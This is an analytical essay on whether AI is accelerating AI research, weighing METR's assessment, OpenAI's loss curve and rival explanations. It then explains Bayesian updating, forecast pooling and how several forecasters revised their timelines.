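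OpenAI's models improved greatly during those flat years, mostly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Because capability can rise a lot while loss stays flat, we can't infer the change in capability from a sevenfold change in the slope of loss.

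OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and a curve that doesn't correct for this would make early progress look slower than it was. That could exaggerate the contrast with later progress, but it could not by itself produce a sharp fall almost two years later.

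Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Loss falls over time at both companies, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions against relying on loss alone because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The two companies' losses also aren't directly comparable, because a model's loss depends on the text it predicts and on how its developer divides that text into tokens. To compare them properly, the companies would have to test their base models on the same text and report the loss per character.

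OpenAI's loss has broken with its trend, but two broader capability indices, one of them Epoch AI's, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a short METR note on why they differ. METR suggests that some models gain more than others from producing more tokens. A better base model might then improve the final product less than expected if it makes poorer use of a long chain of reasoning. METR offers this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

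### One speed-up for each company

In a comment on METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration by separating the 2024 trend break by company. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the near-doubling of the pace that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, whereas one might expect the overall pace to have doubled twice, to four times the original, if AI had sped up research on top of the 2024 gains.

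On this reading, both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it about a year after OpenAI. That would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the combined record before October 2025 includes OpenAI's faster growth.

This is a strong objection to treating the index alone as evidence of automation. It is weaker against METR's overall conclusion, because METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The two accounts overlap on 2025, when METR thinks other factors were important. They differ mainly on why the faster pace has lasted.

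An earlier forecast offers a partial test. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' computing and could no longer grow faster than the rest. The time horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and in November it was still growing at about that rate. Something may have taken over from reinforcement learning, or the slowdown may not have started yet, since the forecast has another year to run.

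### A backlog of delayed work

Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because the measure excludes it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes another cause that doesn't involve automation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The trend line bends at almost exactly the time of Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

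On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements but could not use them in a large new model, while the company acquired more computing power than its old models needed. Once it fixed the problem, it would have used the accumulated ideas and the spare computing power together. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2. That would have left time for a larger training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

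Averaging the fall in loss over the whole period shows how much of the change a backlog could explain. Loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months if the new slope held. The total of 0.19 over four years is about 0.047 a year, which is about twice the old slope rather than seven times.

gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others should have to beat. That seems fair, given how well the dates match. It would be a better explanation still if the loss stopped falling so quickly once the old ideas ran out. It also has nothing to say about Anthropic, whose acceleration METR measured on a different scale and dated to several months earlier.

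### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | The pace keeps rising as models get better at research | Output of similar teams with and without the newest model |
| One boost from reinforcement learning | Each company settles at a new, steady pace | Monthly computing for reinforcement learning, and scores on skills it does not train |
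| Backlog of pretraining work | Loss soon falls more slowly again | The date of each idea behind the improved models |

The forecasts in the middle column take time to test, and they overlap, because automation that runs into diminishing returns could also settle at a steady pace, which would look just like a single boost. Using a combined index can also make a change in pace hard to see. As dprkay suggests, benchmark designers respond to the latest models, which may tend to turn progress on the index into straight lines.

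The companies could answer the question faster with records they already have. OpenAI, for example, could list the 20 changes that most reduced its models' loss in 2026. If people had thought of most of them in 2024, gw would be right. If most came from experiments that AI proposed and ran in 2026, that would be direct evidence of automation. A company could also withhold its newest model from a randomly chosen set of research teams for two months and compare their results with those of the other teams. This would slow down a company in a race, but it would remove much of the doubt about whether the results were due to hiring, computing power or which teams already used AI most.

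Another useful check is whether models are also improving faster at skills that companies do not train for. Faster pretraining research should improve models at almost everything, while reinforcement learning helps most with the kinds of task it rewards. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions, so this result fits nostalgebraist's explanation better than a general speed-up of research. But WeirdML is only one test, and gains from better pretraining in 2026 may not have shown up in its results yet.

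### Earlier automation and continued acceleration

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if METR's conclusions are right, they are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, because AI is already better at research than Davidson had thought and is improving faster. They are only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power.

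Davidson splits the feedback loop of the growth model into three stages: better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. As an invented example, suppose one more point on the capabilities index raises research labour by 20%, but total effort by only 8% because computing is limited. If the next point requires 6% more effort, it takes about 2% less time than the last one, so progress speeds up. If it requires 10% more effort, it takes about 2% more time, so progress slows down even though AI does more of the work.

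Davidson changed his mind most about how much research labour better models supply, since a moderate gain in capability seems to have increased it greatly. He changed his mind less about whether labour can make up for scarce computing. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing contradicts the strictest view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing, but a shortage could still appear later. An early shortage is less likely because METR found nothing obvious that would block further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

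This part of the argument assumes that labour grew faster while computing did not. Tadepalli disputes the assumption about computing used for research. If he is right, the past year is weaker evidence that labour can replace experiments, because researchers also got more computing to run them.

Even if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, rather than AI's help with research, a given amount of research effort produced more progress than people had expected, which also strengthens the loop. Davidson concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but is still uncertain, and he is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project is. He also notes that full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

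### From twice the pace to superintelligence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a much more alarming conclusion. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She starts from a doubling in the overall pace of progress and works back to how much AI must have sped up researchers.

Capability depends on both training computing and better software, so if computing grows at its old rate, software has to do more than double its pace. If software used to supply a share s of progress, its new pace must be

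(2 − (1 − s))/s = 1 + 1/s

times the old one. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and research computing matter equally to software progress, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. The required increase grows over time because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Cotra therefore settles on roughly 10 times. This means that researchers accomplish as much as if they did everything, including thinking and talking to each other, ten times as fast.

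Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because METR gave the polls little weight and the estimate of 10 is very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier found even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. Tadepalli's point about research computing also affects the calculation. If Anthropic increased computing in step with labour, doubling or tripling the pace of software progress would at first need only two to three times the labour, instead of four to nine times.

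Cotra then supposes that the gains compound: better models speed up researchers, who build still better models. On what she calls a naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year. A toy calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the compounding. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of old progress takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, infinitely many steps take only 12 months in total, much as in Solomonoff's example. If each step multiplies the pace by only 1.4, they take about 21 months. If the pace stays at double, a year brings two years' worth of old progress. METR's estimates of the speed-up so far run from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to show which of these paths Anthropic is on.

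## Revising a forecast when the underlying rate may have changed

Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic's faster pace will fade, hold or keep rising. A forecaster can give each possibility a probability, then use Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities based on how likely each possibility made the latest result.

### Three hypotheses and one result

Suppose AI progress has recently sped up. A forecaster gives a 40% chance that the trend slows back to its old rate, 40% that it continues at the new one, and 20% that it accelerates further. The next model is then much better than even the new trend predicted. The table gives invented probabilities for such a result under each hypothesis. The forecaster multiplies the first two columns to get 0.008, 0.08 and 0.12, then divides each product by their total, 0.208.

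| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows back | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Continues | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 60% | 58% |

The answer depends heavily on the forecaster's initial 20% for acceleration. Starting from 5%, with the rest split equally, acceleration would have ended at 22%. Starting from 1%, it would have reached only 5%, and the forecaster would have needed four such model results in a row to get past 50%. Someone who had ruled acceleration out would still give it zero, put 91% on "continues", and attribute the new model's result to luck. This is the practical reason to keep some probability on hypotheses that seem far-fetched.

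If the next model had not beaten the trend, that would also have been evidence, and the probability of acceleration would have fallen from 20% to 10%. Before the result, the forecaster has a 20.8% chance of ending at 58% and a 79.2% chance of ending at 10%, which averages to the original 20%. The same holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so nobody can expect in advance to become more confident. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls people's reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic "suspiciously asymmetric". A fair test for such asymmetry is to ask someone who was alarmed by a doubled pace what finding would have reassured them, and by how much.

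### How to overreact

The three hypotheses leave out a one-off jump, such as a company clearing a backlog of delayed work. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 20% chance, taken equally from "slows back" and "continues", and thinks the surprising result was as likely under a jump as under acceleration. After the update, acceleration and the jump each have a probability of 39%, whereas acceleration had 58% in the first version. The arithmetic in that version was correct, but its figure for acceleration was too high because it omitted another possible cause of the result.

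Only a further result can distinguish acceleration from a jump. Suppose the next model shows ordinary progress, which has a 10% chance under acceleration, 30% if the trend is slowing back and 60% under the other two hypotheses. The probability of acceleration then falls to 10%, and that of a jump rises to 59%. A forecaster who had announced an era of faster progress after the first result would have to retract that claim within months.

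Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Within eleven days, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had all made alarming forecasts in public. Lifland's group named the METR report as the biggest single influence on its forecast, and Patel cited it too. If a reader treated these three reactions to one report as three independent results of the kind in the table, the probability of acceleration would rise from 20% to 93%. The report may deserve less weight than a clean measurement, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

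In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people are overreacting, but also complains that many should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies described their own pace. A large revision can therefore be the right size even if it comes late.

A surprising result can show that AI is more capable than expected without showing that it is improving faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Redwood Research had expected it to be only about four times as long. The estimate was therefore off by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, which is about nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster could correct for this by raising the whole trend line without changing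 its slope. Redwood Research also raised its expected pace for the year, partly because more useful AI should speed up research. Raising the pace calls for some caution, because the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies seemed to be two or three times *shorter* than on METR's.

### Weighing a base rate against a causal model

A forecaster may also be unsure which method to trust. Suppose a base rate gives a 5% chance of a milestone by 2036 and a causal model of research automation gives 60%. If the base rate gets 70% of the weight, the combined forecast is about 22%. The weights should change as the methods succeed or fail, by the same rule as before. The historical rate of solving famous conjectures gave about a one in 2,000 chance that two or more Millennium problems would be solved in a single year. If the causal model had given one in 20, such a year would have raised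 its weight from 30% to 98%.

That condition matters because few people wrote down such a probability beforehand, and a model built afterwards can always be made to fit the result. The new weight also applies only to similar milestones, such as other problems whose solutions a computer can check.

### Pooling many forecasts

The usual alternative to weighing methods is to ask many people and combine their answers. The rule for combining them can make a large difference, so a published forecast should state which rule was used. If one person gives 1% and another 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the square root of their product is about 0.1, which gives a probability of about 9%. This method gives more influence to a confident doubter, whereas one confident believer can dominate the ordinary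 average.

Pooling forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that come from an assumption everybody shares. A pooled forecast can also change just because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this second problem by comparing 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 15% raised their answer by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

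### Revising in public

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts with reasons, so its changes are unusually easy to follow. Its forecasts in April and August centred on the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, which was a judgement about the milestone rather than an extrapolation from a trend.

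In August the group combined extrapolations of the time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes programmers), giving each its own weight. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's employees had reported, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives just over nine months.

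All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds because the same people chose the inputs to every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland then moved his own date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the group's 2025 model, choosing 2030 over its December 2028 date for a similar milestone, and thinks that adjustment has held up. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

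The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now focused on when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than use the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

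| Method used in November | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Model runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The last row uses the same method as the three-hypothesis example, on a larger scale. The group ran its model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. Speed-ups that large were rare in the model, so the February date rests on a few extreme runs. Adding one more measurement, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, moved the date noticeably later, which is a sign that the estimate is weakly constrained. The group tried to work out why its model had been so wrong but reached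 no strong conclusion. Until it does, the simpler extrapolations probably deserve at least as much trust.

A forecaster who revises regularly can also check whether the revisions keep going in the same direction. If each revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later, the chance of five in a row toward earlier dates is about 3%, and a forecaster who sees such a run should probably have moved further the first time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions don't show this pattern, since they moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

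### The forecasts of late 2026

Two other forecasts come from interviews. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. The table lists the milestones from each interview and from the expert panel separately.

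| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Above 50% |
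| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three |

The panel's 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives this century. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. The question also requires more than half of the panelists to agree that such a system exists, which would take longer than building it.

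Many of the shorter forecasts have a condition too. Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date on that assumption, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would rule it out by then, the overall chance is at most about 35%. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters earned their reputations on technical trends, but that outcomes will increasingly depend on politics and economics, which are much harder to predict. A good record of forecasting test scores is therefore little help in estimating the chance of a slowdown.

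### Why the dates differ

The panel's date is a pooled expert prior, and it seems to include an expectation that progress will slow. The median expert forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 but gave an even chance of reaching eight hours only by 2030. That is 1.23 doublings in three to four years, or one every 29 to 39 months, compared with about one every seven months in the long-run trend. Some panelists may have expected METR's tasks to run out, or answered the two questions without comparing them. The panel finished on 11 May, before AI solved a Millennium problem and before METR's assessment, so its date can't be cited as the experts' view of either.

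Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the "software-only singularity", meaning a feedback loop that lasts a long time without more computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in this, and says it is also his main disagreement with Christiano. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to fully automate their research, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and expects present weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

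Their probabilities are closer than their dates suggest. Someone who gives the same probability to full automation and to the acceleration following it would need about 71% for each to get above 50% overall, while 45% for each gives Erdil's 20%. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, so a single result that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not would raise Erdil's probability to 50%. The two agreed in the interview that the difference was not huge and that either probability calls for serious planning.

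Erdil's two probabilities also reflect a mixture of hypotheses. If we treat the milestones as the same, a 20% chance before 2029 implies a hazard rate of about 10% a year, and reaching 50% by the end of 2040 then requires only about 4% a year. The yearly chance is highest now because a feedback loop, if one is coming, will probably come soon, and automation will be slower without one. If 2028 ends without an explosion, Erdil's forecast should move later. In 2025 Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a full replacement for remote workers would arrive around 2045, so the date has moved about five years earlier if the milestones are close enough to compare.

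Christiano's one-in-three estimate depends on the same feedback loop. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as most worried that automation is rapidly increasing both the quality and the quantity of the labour going into AI research. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same future in 2016. So the theory is old, but there is new evidence that it has begun to apply. Patel's forecast rests more on AI's success in mathematics, which he expects AI to repeat in AI research.

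Narayanan rejects the inference that automating tasks will speed up progress. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship only moderately faster and still need people. He expects the same in research, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work in between. This is a reference-class forecast that relies mainly on one closely related case. He made the argument in September, before METR's assessment. The doubled pace is evidence against the claim that automation changes little, but not against the claim that people will remain a bottleneck.

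Tadepalli accepts more of the evidence but still doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. One reason is that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that data will be scarce in other fields, and METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about that. Another reason is that large reported speed-ups have implausible consequences. In one model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI.

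OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing or staff they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the computing or 40% of the staff, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. This is a better question than asking people how productive they feel, but it measures only what newer models add to GPT-5.2. Since GPT-5.2 is itself capable, 1.3 is too low for AI as a whole. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

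### Signs that a prior has lost its basis

- Results keep landing in the same tail. The indicator is the share of settled questions that come out above the forecaster's stated 90th percentile. With ten independent questions, ideally from different fields, three or more would do so only about 7% of the time.
- Machines make most of the attempts. Count the serious attempts on a problem each year and what each one costs. Once a single year holds more attempts than the whole earlier record, a rate per calendar year no longer describes the search.
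- AI itself has sharply raised the pace. Anthropic set a threshold for this in advance: overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. Its stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.
- Researchers would pay heavily to keep their AI. The indicator is the share of computing or staff they would give up for it, asked every few months against the same old model. A rising share means that the human effort behind the old rate explains less and less of the new one.
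- The obstacle an expert named has gone. This needs a number agreed on beforehand. If someone puts a milestone decades away because models can't be trusted with a week's work, the number is an 80% time horizon of 40 hours, and the forecast is due for revision on the day a model reaches it.
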